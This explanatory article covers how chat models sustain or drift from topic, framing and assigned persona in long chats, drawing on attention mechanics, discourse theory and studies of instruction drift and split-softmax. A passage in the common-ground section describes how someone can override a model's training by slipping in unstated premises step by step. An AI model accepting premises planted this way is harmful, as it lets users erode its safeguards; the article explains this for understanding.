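# How language models keep a topic, framing and persona over long conversations, and why they lose them

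## What a language model carries from one turn to the next

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training such a model further to answer messages as a helpful assistant. In a long conversation, the assistant's replies usually keep to the topic, the assumptions already agreed, and a recognisable character. Sometimes one of these changes without anyone asking for it, which researchers call drift. Both consistency and drift need explaining because the model has no running memory of the conversation and reads the text so far afresh to produce each reply.

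In an invented example, a publisher runs a writing tool on a chat model and instructs the model to answer as Marta, a gruff harbour-master who never uses more than three sentences. A novelist explains that in her book the tides stopped in 1911, and asks how the port would cope. Marta grumbles about silt. A dozen messages later, after much talk of dredging, the novelist types only "And the ferry?" A good reply deals with running a ferry into a silted harbour that has no tide, in two or three surly sentences.

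The *topic* is what the conversation is about at that moment, and a model that loses it might answer with general facts about ferries. The *framing* is whatever the conversation treats as settled, here that the tides have stopped. A model that loses it might object that the Moon causes tides and that they cannot stop. The *persona* is the character the replies express, with its identity, traits, manner and commitments. A model that loses it might answer as a cheerful assistant, listing five numbered considerations and asking whether the novelist would like more. A model can lose any one of these and keep the others. For example, a reply could keep Marta's gruff voice but be about the wrong subject. A model can also keep a framing too long. If the novelist asks whether she can walk out on the sands near her own house tomorrow, an answer that still assumes a world without tides could lead to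 her drowning.

### The text a model reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone can download. Their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. The larger model passes each token through 36 layers of computation and can take in 131,072 tokens at a time.

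A model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next token. The context window is the maximum size of that context, including the reply in progress. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory". Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, and some older ones have windows of 200,000.

Inside the context window, a chat is a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains how software builds this sequence. The software wraps each message in control tokens that mark where the message starts and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. It then adds the tokens that open an assistant message, and the model continues from there. If a developer leaves out these opening tokens, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering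 it, so formatting partly determines which side of the conversation the model takes.

The system prompt is the block of instructions that whoever deploys the model puts at the start of the context. Marta's description would go there. In an example from Hugging Face, the system prompt describes a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. When the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model answers in pirate dialect that helicopters are not food. Developers train models to give such instructions priority. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank messages in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. But this ranking is only learned, because the system prompt reaches the model as tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the other tokens can weaken its influence.

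### What persists between turns

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during a chat. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them. Anything specific to one conversation has to come from the context, which the developer's software has to supply again on every turn (one user message and the reply). OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so to continue a chat, the developer sends the earlier messages again along with the new one. OpenAI can also store the history on its own servers, but it still counts the earlier tokens as input to every new reply and bills for them.

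Services do keep some results of earlier computation, but these add no information to the conversation's text, so they are not a separate memory. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design these models use. When the network it describes generates text, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Adding text at the end therefore doesn't change the computation for earlier tokens, and a stored copy of that computation equals what a second run would produce. Caching saves time and money, but cached tokens take up as much of the window as any others, as Anthropic tells its customers.

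However, the context on a later turn sometimes omits text the model wrote earlier. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI instructs developers to remove the gpt-oss models' past reasoning from later turns, so the context on turn five includes the model's earlier conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's older models also lose their past reasoning, while its newer ones keep it by default.

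Very long conversations don't fit in the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary itself and a developer can choose to keep the most recent turns word for word. OpenAI's version passes forward an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a person cannot always inspect what has been kept. In both versions, the summary is the model's only access to the turns it replaced. If it records that a novelist is asking about a silted port but omits the tides, the model loses that framing unless a retained message mentions it.

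### How earlier text reaches the next token

Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each layer the model holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the context, and these vectors are its activations. An attention head multiplies each activation by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token serves as a search request, and the keys of the tokens before it are what the search compares it against. Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation as

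Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key. For a single token the steps are short. The head takes the dot product of its query with every available key, which gives one score per token, and divides the scores by √d to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in those proportions.

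Suppose three tokens have scaled attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token arrives with a score of 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.40, although its own score hasn't changed, because the weights must sum to 1. A decline in the system prompt's share of attention is therefore a plausible reason for instructions to stop working. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, found that this share drops from one turn to the next.

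What a head produces, the model adds to the current token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It starts as the vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

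The feed-forward network is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it. In the gpt-oss models, the stream is 2,880 numbers wide. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the context, and repeats the process for the next one.

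The residual stream accumulates across layers at a single token, not from turn to turn. Attention links the word "gruff" in the system prompt to a reply fifty messages later. It lets the model use what it computed at the earlier token when it processes the later one, either directly or through tokens in between. Direct attention can cover less than the full context window. In the gpt-oss models, every other layer has attention heads that reach back only 128 tokens, so in a long chat half of the layers cannot attend directly to the system prompt.

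### What training adds

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which for gpt-oss was trillions of tokens. Much of that text has speakers in it, and predicting a speaker's next words means predicting what someone of that kind would say. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes the pretrained network, which has no settled character of its own, as able to play many characters.

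Post-training then turns this general predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on curated conversations, reward it for replies that people prefer, and in some cases train it to follow a written specification of how it should behave. Anthropic likens this to picking one character from a huge cast and placing it centre stage. Developers only partly determine that character, because it also draws on associations in the pretraining text. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards this character but "only loosely tethers them to it".

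In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in the context, without any change to its weights. If a prompt lists four English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fifth English word, the model will probably write the French for it, even without an instruction to translate. Elhage and colleagues traced a simple form of this in very small transformers to what they call induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. In a conversation, the model's own earlier replies also serve as examples, so a dozen surly answers from Marta should make another surly answer more likely.

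A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. To find directions for characters, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations over the answers that expressed a role well enough. Each role could yield two averages, one from answers that took on the role fully and one from answers in which the model played the part but still called itself an AI. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction, and the dot product of a new activation with that direction measures how far the model has moved along it. The Assistant Axis, which gives the paper its title, is the direction that separates the default character from the average of the others.

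Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction's vector to the activations while the model is writing, or by limiting how far the activations may move along that direction. It also tests whether the direction influences a trait or merely accompanies it, because pushing along a direction that merely accompanies a trait should make little difference. Lu and colleagues found that pushing models away from the Assistant end did make them take on other identities more readily.

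### Default personas, assigned personas and drift

The Assistant persona is the default character that post-training builds into the weights, so it needs no prompt. Marta, an assigned persona, exists only in the context, as do the topic and the framing. If the text that establishes her disappears, the model can't recover her from its weights.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied a case where some of that text did disappear. A personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could message its user. The cause was Paul's software, which supplied Paul's description when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there in full. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the software's repeated automated check-in messages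 caused the problem, but none of 46 trials went wrong when the description was in the system prompt on every turn.

Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. After one to fifteen check-in messages, 37 of 40 sessions without the description showed some failure, compared with none of 20 sessions with it. More check-ins did not make failure more likely. Restoring the description mid-conversation restored the Paul persona in all five cases. Earlier conversation could also support the persona. When a conversation rich in the persona came just before the description was removed from the system prompt, none of 20 sessions disowned Paul. Normal conversation did not reliably indicate that the agent still had the persona. Of 18 agents that had seemingly recovered after the user contradicted them, none identified itself as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with 15 of 17 agents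 whose description had stayed in place.

The agents mostly called themselves Claude, which suggests a return to the trained default. The evidence for this is weaker, because the surrounding software's own system prompt stayed in the context and may have supplied an identity. The study also covers only one model. It does establish that a model can have a persona's whole history in its context and still not speak as that persona.

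Drift here means a change that nobody instructed. If the novelist writes "drop the voice and tell me plainly" and the model stops speaking as Marta, it has followed an instruction. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for departures from two different starting points. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) applies it to a model's divergence from an assigned role, and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) applies it to movement away from the personality that the provider built in. Both cite the same experiment by Li and colleagues, who reported drift within eight rounds of conversation. That experiment tested whether models kept to system prompts such as "Always reply in French", not whether they kept their default persona. The two kinds of drift can run in opposite directions. When a model playing Paul starts answering as Claude, it has lost the assigned persona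 and returned to the default one.

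## What keeps a conversation on topic, according to discourse theory

The agents that stopped answering as Paul still had the whole conversation in their context, but a model also has to work out which parts of it matter for the next reply. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists studied the same problem in human conversation decades before chat models existed. Their theories explain topic by why people are talking and what they are focusing on from one sentence to the next, and framing by what they have agreed to take for granted. None of these theories deals with persona.

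### Purposes and open topics

*Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) divides the structure of a conversation into three parts. Linguistic structure is the grouping of utterances into segments, much as words group into phrases. Intentional structure is the purpose of each segment and how those purposes relate to each other. Attentional state is a record of the objects, properties, relations and purposes that are most prominent at a given moment.

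In this account, a conversation has one main purpose, and each segment has a purpose that contributes to it. These purposes are intentions that succeed only if the listener recognises them. For example, a compliment fails if the listener doesn't recognise it as one, whereas a shout of "boo" can startle someone who doesn't know why anybody shouted. One purpose dominates another if achieving the second helps to achieve the first. If settling a question about silt helps the novelist work out how her port would cope, the purpose of the whole conversation dominates that of the segment about silt. Grosz and Sidner thought that no finite list could hold every purpose a speaker might have. Listeners don't need such a list, because only a few kinds of relation between purposes matter for structure.

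Speakers may leave their main purpose unstated for a long time. Grosz and Sidner analysed a 16-clause essay whose main purpose was to persuade parents and teachers to guard the young against seeing too many films. The writer stated this purpose directly only in the last clause.

Attentional state works as a stack, a list in which the newest item sits on top and comes off first. Each segment has a focus space, which holds the segment's purpose and whatever the segment has made prominent. When a new segment serves the purpose of the current one, its focus space goes on top. When it serves a purpose further down, the spaces above that purpose come off before the new one goes on. Things in lower spaces are usually still accessible, but less accessible than those in the top space. If the top space contains a red ball and the space below it contains another, "the red ball" means the one in the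 top space. "The green truck" can still refer to a green truck that appears only in the lower space.

In the novelist's conversation, the bottom space holds her main purpose and the fact that the tides stopped in 1911. The space above it is for dredging. The question "And the ferry?" doesn't contribute to the discussion of dredging, so a space for the ferry replaces the dredging space. The bottom space still holds the fact about the tides, so a good answer takes it into account.

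A transformer has no built-in way to remove a finished topic from a stack. Grosz and Sidner meant attentional state to summarise earlier utterances so that a complete history of the conversation would be unnecessary. A chat model's context, however, normally includes digressions that ended long ago, and its attention heads can still give them weight. If the model treats a digression as finished, it does so because of something it learned in training.

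### Centering: focus from one sentence to the next

The stack explains movement between segments, while *Centering* (Grosz, Weinstein and Joshi, 1995) deals with consecutive utterances inside a single segment. The paper compares two versions of a story about John, who goes to his favourite music store to buy a piano and arrives as the store is closing. In the first version, John is the subject of every sentence. In the second, the store is the subject of every second sentence. Both give the same information, but the second is harder to follow. Grosz and colleagues conjectured that each switch of subject makes the reader infer more.

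The theory describes this with three terms:

- The *forward-looking centers* of an utterance, written Cf, are the things it mentions that the next utterance could take up. They are ranked by prominence. In English the ranking depends largely on grammar, with the subject first, then objects, then everything else.
- The *backward-looking center*, Cb, is the one thing that links an utterance to the utterance just before it. It is the highest-ranked forward-looking center of the previous utterance that the current one also mentions. The first utterance of a segment has none.
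- The *preferred center*, Cp, is the highest-ranked forward-looking center of the current utterance. It serves as a prediction of the next Cb.

Grosz and colleagues defined three kinds of transition between utterances: continuing, retaining and shifting. Brennan, Friedman and Pollard (1987) then split shifting in two. Walker, Iida and Cote (1994), in *Japanese Discourse and the Process of Centering*, set out the result as follows:

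| | Cb is unchanged, or the previous utterance had none | Cb has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Cb is also the Cp** | Continue | Smooth shift |
| **Cb is not the Cp** | Retain | Rough shift |

Continuing is the most coherent transition, followed by retaining, the smooth shift and the rough shift. Under a separate rule, if a speaker uses a pronoun for anything carried over from the previous utterance, they must also use one for the Cb. In a passage about John, "He called up Mike yesterday" should therefore not be followed by "John wanted to meet him urgently", because the second sentence uses a pronoun for Mike but names John, who is the Cb. A reader may suspect that this is a different John.

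Walker and colleagues tested the ranking of transitions on native speakers of Japanese, which lets speakers omit a subject or object where English would use a pronoun. One of their examples is below, with the pronouns filled in. The last utterance has two rows because it is ambiguous.

| Utterance | Cf, in order | Cb | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taroo was reading a book in the park. | Taroo, book | none | none |
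| He went into a shop to buy a cola. | Taroo, cola | Taroo | Continue |
| Ziroo met him there by chance. | Ziroo, Taroo | Taroo | Retain |
| He invited him to a movie. (Ziroo invited Taroo.) | Ziroo, Taroo | Ziroo | Smooth shift |
| He invited him to a movie. (Taroo invited Ziroo.) | Taroo, Ziroo | Ziroo | Rough shift |

In the second utterance Taroo is both the link to the first and the subject, so the center continues. In the third he is still the link, but Ziroo now ranks highest, which signals that the story may be about to turn to Ziroo. Both men appear in the fourth utterance, so its link to the third, the Cb, has to be Ziroo, the third's top-ranked center. The grammar leaves open who invited whom. Centering predicts that people will prefer the smooth shift, in which Ziroo does the inviting, and 32 of 34 informants chose that reading. They answered by email with no time limit, so the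 result is evidence of their settled judgements but not of the speed or order of their thoughts.

In centering, the Cb must come from the utterance immediately before. If the last message about dredging did not mention a ferry, "And the ferry?" has no Cb, yet the question makes sense. A sentence's purpose can also override centering, even when the two sentences are adjacent. *Centering theory and the Italian pronominal system* (Di Eugenio, 1990) gives the example "Luisa has left her husband", followed by a sentence with no stated subject, "used to beat the children and get drunk". Centering favours Luisa as the missing subject, but Italian speakers understand it to be the husband, because the sentence explains why she left.

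Relations such as explanation, reason and result hold a text together even where no person or object recurs. Liu and Strube (2025), in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment*, trained models to grade the coherence of texts. The models graded more accurately on three benchmarks when given information about both these relations and recurring entities. A measure that counts only recurring entities will therefore miss part of what keeps a conversation on topic.

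### What a conversation takes for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced common ground as a feature of everyday conversation in 1978, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Common ground is the information that participants presume they share. *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows with an example that having the same information is not enough. If Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say she will be in town tomorrow, both know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends them a joint email, her visit becomes common ground between them.

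Von Fintel (2000), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation?*, described how assertions change common ground. The context set is the set of possible worlds in which everything in the common ground is true. When the participants accept an assertion, they discard the worlds in which it is false:

new context set = old context set ∩ worlds in which the assertion is true

When Marta goes along with the novelist's statement that the tides stopped in 1911, the two of them rule out, for the purposes of their conversation, every world in which the tides kept running. Nobody has to believe the statement. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice sees Bob holding his baby daughter and asks, "how old is he?" Bob may just give the child's age, because a correction would distract from the conversation. He accepts for the moment that the baby is a boy while still believing she is a girl.

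Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared what a conversation presupposes to the score in baseball. Sider, in *Lewis on Scorekeeping*, explains that "score" here means the full state of the game, not just the count of runs. Whether a play is correct depends on that state, just as whether a remark is acceptable depends on the state of the conversation. But while a baseball player cannot make an illegal play legal by making it, Lewis argued that a remark that needs a missing presupposition tends to create it, which makes the remark acceptable. He called this accommodation. For example, if a colleague says "I have to collect my sister from the station", listeners who had never heard of the sister silently add her existence to the common ground.

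Accommodation has limits, and philosophers disagree about where they lie. The MIT lecture notes *Philosophy of Language* discuss whether people who readily fill a gap in this way would also give up an existing belief. Lewis's rule applies only when other things are equal. *Accommodation in a Language Game* (2015), by the linguist Craige Roberts, examines what that condition covers and how listeners recognise a presupposition.

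Roberts's idea of the question under discussion connects common ground to topic. In her account, a conversation is a joint attempt to answer questions, and the open questions form a stack. An assertion is relevant if it at least partly answers the question on top, and a new question is relevant if answering it would help to answer the one beneath. Listeners can use the stack to work out questions that nobody has fully stated. In a conversation about a silted port with no tide, for example, they can understand "And the ferry?" as asking how a ferry would run there.

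Together, these ideas explain how a framing can enter a conversation without being stated. Suppose a user discussing poetry with an assistant asks, "Which of the poems you wrote before they restricted you do you miss most?" The question under discussion is which poem the assistant misses most. A direct answer has to go along with the premises that the assistant wrote poems, that somebody later restricted it, and that it misses some of those poems. If the assistant names a poem, the transcript then contains premises that both sides appear to accept, although neither asserted them.

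The model could still object on the next turn, but it would have to leave the user's question to do so, and every later message that relies on the premises makes them look better established. Someone who wants to override a model's training can introduce premises this way, one small step at a time. Going along with the premises doesn't require believing them, just as Bob doesn't believe that his daughter is a boy. Whether going along with them changes what the model internally represents as true is a separate question.

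### Tests on language models

Jiang, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Investigating the Role of Centering Theory in the Context of Neural Coreference*, asked whether neural networks conform to centering without being trained to. They studied coreference resolvers, programs that decide which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Using each resolver's decisions, they computed how well a document fitted centering, then shuffled its sentences and computed the fit again. A score of 100 means the original order fitted centering better than every shuffled version, and a score near 50 means it did no better than a random order. A combined centering measure scored 83.6 with human annotators' coreference decisions, 82.6 with a well-trained resolver's, and 46.4 with a barely trained one's.

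Jiang and colleagues then compared 8,600 saved versions of several resolvers. Centering scores rose with the accuracy of the resolver, with a correlation of 0.88, but levelled off once accuracy reached about 50% on the standard scale. Modern resolvers are well above that, so closer agreement with centering no longer explains their improvement. They also need knowledge of the world, which centering doesn't provide. For example, one news text reported that Zelensky urged sanctions on Russia and then that he wanted more nations to embargo "its oil". A reader has to know what sanctions are for to see that "its" refers to Russia.

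Jiang and colleagues investigated where the coherence information came from by changing the word vectors that the resolvers started from. SpanBERT, a pretrained transformer, gives each word a vector that depends on the surrounding text, while GloVe, an older method, gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. Resolvers built on SpanBERT reached high centering scores very early in training and improved little afterwards, but the scores of those built on GloVe rose gradually. Jiang and colleagues concluded that SpanBERT's vectors already contained much of the coherence information.

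This evidence is indirect because the scores measure the resolvers' decisions, not the embeddings. The barely trained resolver that scored 46.4 was built on SpanBERT too, so a resolver needs some training before it can use whatever the embeddings contain. SpanBERT is also not a chat model and does not write replies.

Standard centering drops an entity as soon as one utterance does not mention it. When Jiang and colleagues let entities fade gradually instead, the correlation with the resolvers' accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

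Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *MT-PINGEVAL*, studied conversations between two chat models playing cooperative games in which each has information the other lacks. In one game, each player sees a position from the same chess match, and they must decide whose position came earlier. In another, one player describes a photograph and the other picks it out from six. In a third, each player has a list of people, and they must find the one person on both lists. Of the remaining two games, one involves questions about a pair of images and the other involves matching geometric shapes.

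The limit was 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns, where a turn is a single message from one player. Each player could use 128 tokens in total, divided equally over the turns. Extra turns should never hurt, because the players can split one long message into several short ones. They should help if the players use each answer to choose the next question.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each game on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and found that performance usually stayed flat or fell as the number of turns grew. They saw similar trends in newer Gemini models. On questions about two images, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.5% correct at 2 turns to 58.8% at 16 with its reasoning mode on, but rose from 53.2% to 59.3% with it off. In the photograph game, every model got worse, mainly because the players stopped too soon. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average,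 although the prompt encouraged players to keep talking until they were sure.

Eisenstein and colleagues used centering to check whether the players were losing focus. They scored each dialogue as

coherence = 3C + 2R + S

where C, R and S are the proportions of continue, retain and smooth-shift transitions. Rough shifts earn nothing, so scores run from 0 to 3. Most fell between 1 and 2. The highest was 2.41, for Gemini 2.5 Pro playing chess without reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered coherence even in games where it improved accuracy.

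Dialogues could be highly coherent even when the players had no plan. Some dialogues in the people-matching game scored about 2.2 for coherence, yet the players were largely guessing. "Do you know a Pisces?" followed by "I don't know a Pisces" is coherent but makes very little progress. With 16 turns, a simple program that proposed a random person each time beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

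People playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used about 60 words per photograph between them. Their coherence score was 0.86, higher than every model's except Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the people spoke aloud with no word limit and faced 12 distracting images, while the models faced at most six. The scoring method is also crude, since it links messages only when the same noun phrase appears in both, and Eisenstein and colleagues describe no step for working out what a pronoun refers to. A message about "the bowl" followed by one about "it" could therefore count as a break, although in centering theory a pronoun is a sign that the topic has not changed.

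### How seldom models check shared understanding

People maintain common ground through grounding acts, such as asking "which one?", saying "right", or repeating what they think they heard. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people at the same points in existing dialogues. The models produced fewer grounding acts and tended to write as if common ground already existed. Training on human preferences, a common part of post-training, reduced the number further.

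In one people-matching dialogue from the games of Eisenstein and colleagues, a player wrote that it knew two Leos, one of whom worked at Tesla, and then asked about an Ethan who worked at Tesla. Ethan was a different person, listed as a Cancer, but the player hadn't signalled the change, so any reader would take him to be the Leo. The pair still won, because the last message happened to mention an Isabella who was on both lists. The other player selected her without checking the one detail left, her allergy.

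The chess games give some evidence about accommodation. A language model acting as judge found uncritical agreement in 16% to 20% of the dialogues, most often when a player went along with a false or unsupported premise. The players were more selective about proposed answers to the game. When players running on Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted an early proposal, it was correct 95% of the time, compared with 91.4% for that model's games overall. This pattern would be expected if players accept premises without checking them while they concentrate on the question under discussion. But the judge did not separate presupposed premises from openly asserted claims, so it is unclear how much of the agreement was accommodation.

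### Whether a good fit shows the same mechanism

These theories all describe speakers who intend things. The purposes in Grosz and Sidner's account are intentions that a speaker wants others to recognise, and common ground depends on what each person takes the other to accept. A language model could produce text that fits the theories without having any such states. It learned from text by people who had purposes and whose pronouns and changes of topic largely followed these patterns, so a good imitation would follow them too. We should therefore expect a model's output to fit centering whether or not the model tracks a conversation as people do.

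Part of the theory survives this objection. Grosz and Sidner defined attentional state as a property of the conversation, not of the participants' minds, and left open how a person or a computer would keep track of it. On this reading, the theory specifies what any participant has to recover from the text. Purposes are also less of a problem when a model is answering a person, because the person supplies the purpose and the model only has to infer it. No person took part in the private-information games, and the players had to decide for themselves what to ask next, which may be one reason they did so poorly.

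Common ground fits less well, because a model's context and the common ground can contain different things. Marta's instructions are in the context, but a novelist using the publisher's tool may never have seen them. After compaction, the novelist may remember agreeing on something that is no longer in the context. The control tokens around each message indicate who wrote it, but nothing in the format records who has read it. A model that treats its whole context as common ground will sometimes presume too much about what the user knows, as Fred would if he assumed that Barney had received the same email.

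Jiang and colleagues measured correlations, and Eisenstein and colleagues scored finished dialogues, so neither study can show whether a model tracks a center or only reproduces the surface patterns of people who do. Settling this would require intervening inside a model. If researchers found where a model represents the current center, they could switch it from Ziroo to Taroo and see whether the model's reading of "He invited him to a movie" also changed.

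## How attention to the opening instructions changes as a conversation grows

A system prompt stays the same length while the conversation after it grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over its context, a 200-token description of Marta would get 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 2.5% in an 8,000-token one. According to the dilution hypothesis, this shrinking share is why models stop following their opening instructions.

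Real attention heads don't spread their weight evenly, and a modest preference can offset a lot of dilution because softmax is exponential. Suppose every token of Marta's description scores *s* higher than every other token in the context. At 8,000 tokens, the description's share is then

200eˢ / (200eˢ + 7,800)

and an *s* of about 2.3 brings it back to 20%. Arithmetic alone therefore cannot settle whether trained models lose sight of their instructions.

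### Two chatbots with different instructions

Li and colleagues measured the loss by having two copies of one chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and opened with a randomly chosen line, such as a question about celebrity culture, and the other was the agent being tested. They talked for eight rounds, each sending one message per round.

Li and colleagues scored the agent at a given round by replacing that round's user message with a test question and having the agent answer again. A short program marked the answer from 0 to 1. For the instruction "Always reply in French", the test question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the mark was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French. The 100 system prompts covered multiple-choice answers, characters, answer formats, facts to remember, and languages.

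Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 conversations between randomly paired prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from 2023, gradually stopped following its own instruction. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 kept to its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Dilution would explain why an agent loses its own instruction, but not why it adopts its partner's.

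### Attention falls in steps

Li and colleagues then looked at attention itself. They defined the system prompt's share as

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

where n is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α(t,i) is the weight that the token at position t gives to the token at position i. They tracked π(t) through 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, a smaller relative of the model that had drifted, and plotted it for one attention head in the 24th layer.

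In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the share of attention on the system prompt, π(t), stayed nearly level while the agent was writing a reply, then was sharply lower when it began the next one. If attention were uniform, π(t) would equal n/t, where n is the length of the prompt and t is the number of tokens so far, and it would fall a little with every token, whoever wrote it. With a 200-token prompt, a 250-token reply that starts at 1,000 tokens would lower the share from 20% to 16%, and a user message of the same length would then lower it to 13.3%. In the plotted head, text from the other speaker seemed to reduce attention to the system prompt in a way that the agent's own text did not.

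### The cone argument

Li and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation. A convex cone is a set of vectors that includes every sum and every positive multiple of its members. Attention weights are always positive, so an attention head's output is a sum of vectors with positive weights. If all those vectors lie in one convex cone, the output does too.

The argument applies this to a simplified transformer in which each layer computes

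new h = old h + Σₘ Σⱼ αₘⱼ Wₘ hⱼ

where h is the vector at the current token, hⱼ the vector at an earlier token, αₘⱼ the weight that head m gives it, and Wₘ the matrix that head m applies. It makes two assumptions. The vectors of the system prompt lie within a small tolerance ε of a narrow, low-dimensional convex cone, and every Wₘ turns vectors near that cone into other vectors near it. Each layer then adds vectors from the region to a vector already in the region, so the result stays there, and so does the next token that the model generates. By repetition, the whole reply stays there.

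The tolerance grows a little, to

ε′ = ε / √(ε² + cos²θ · (1 − ε²))

where θ is the angle between the cone's axis and its edge. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 60°, ε′ is about 0.2. On this account, the share stays level during a reply because the agent's own text never leaves the region that the system prompt marked out.

A user's message can leave it, for example by introducing a new subject or another language. The smallest convex cone that holds the whole conversation then has to widen. Li and colleagues compared the fraction of all directions that the original cone C₀ covers with the fraction that the widened cone Cₙ covers:

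μ(C₀) / μ(Cₙ) ≲ ε^(d₂ − d₁)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the dimensions of the two cones, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". If ε = 0.1 and the widened cone has three more dimensions, the system prompt's cone covers on the order of a thousandth as much as the widened one. Li and colleagues treat this ratio as similar to π(t), so π(t) should drop whenever the user speaks.

The simplified transformer has no feed-forward networks or normalisation, and it uses its final activation directly as the vector of the next token. A bigger limitation is that the size of a cone doesn't determine how much attention the tokens in it receive. A few unusual words from the user can widen the cone greatly while most tokens stay close to the system prompt, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track where tokens fall inside the cones. They also proved that random user tokens eventually widen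 the cone to the whole space, but the guarantee requires at least four tokens per dimension. That is about 33,000 tokens for the 70B model, which has 8,192 dimensions, while LLaMA2-7B's context window holds 4,096 tokens. The argument shows how steps could arise but doesn't predict their size.

### Raising the system prompt's share

If falling attention causes drift, raising attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, rescales the weights after the softmax so that the system prompt's share becomes πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1:

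- for a token in the system prompt, new α = α · πᵏ / π
- for any other token, new α = α · (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

The weights still sum to 1, and tokens within each group keep their relative weights. With k = 0.5, a share of 2.5% becomes 15.8%, and a share of 20% becomes 44.7%. With k = 1, nothing changes. The formula sets no minimum share, because πᵏ goes to zero as π does, although *Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes the method as guaranteeing one.

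Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One was to repeat the system prompt before some or all of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model once with the system prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

log p̂ = log p(without) + γ · [log p(with) − log p(without)]

If a French word has a log-probability of −2 with the prompt and −5 without it, a γ of 1.5 raises the log-probability from −2 to −0.5, before the software rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

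All three methods can damage a model's other abilities, so Li and colleagues compared them at equal losses of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For a given loss, split-softmax followed instructions as well as the alternatives or better. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round of a conversation but poorly later. Split-softmax did best early on, and repeating the prompt did best in the later rounds, although the repeated prompts took up much of the context window. The comparison used only five system prompts and one model, LLaMA2-70B-chat.

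### Whether lost attention causes the drift

Li and colleagues said they had shown only that attention decay and drift occur together. They measured drift in the 70B chat model and attention in 7B models. Training on human feedback raised the 7B model's attention to the system prompt but did not stop it from falling. *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* (2024) also proposed attention decay as the cause of a similar problem, in which a model told to use a particular counselling strategy gave increasingly general replies as the conversation went on.

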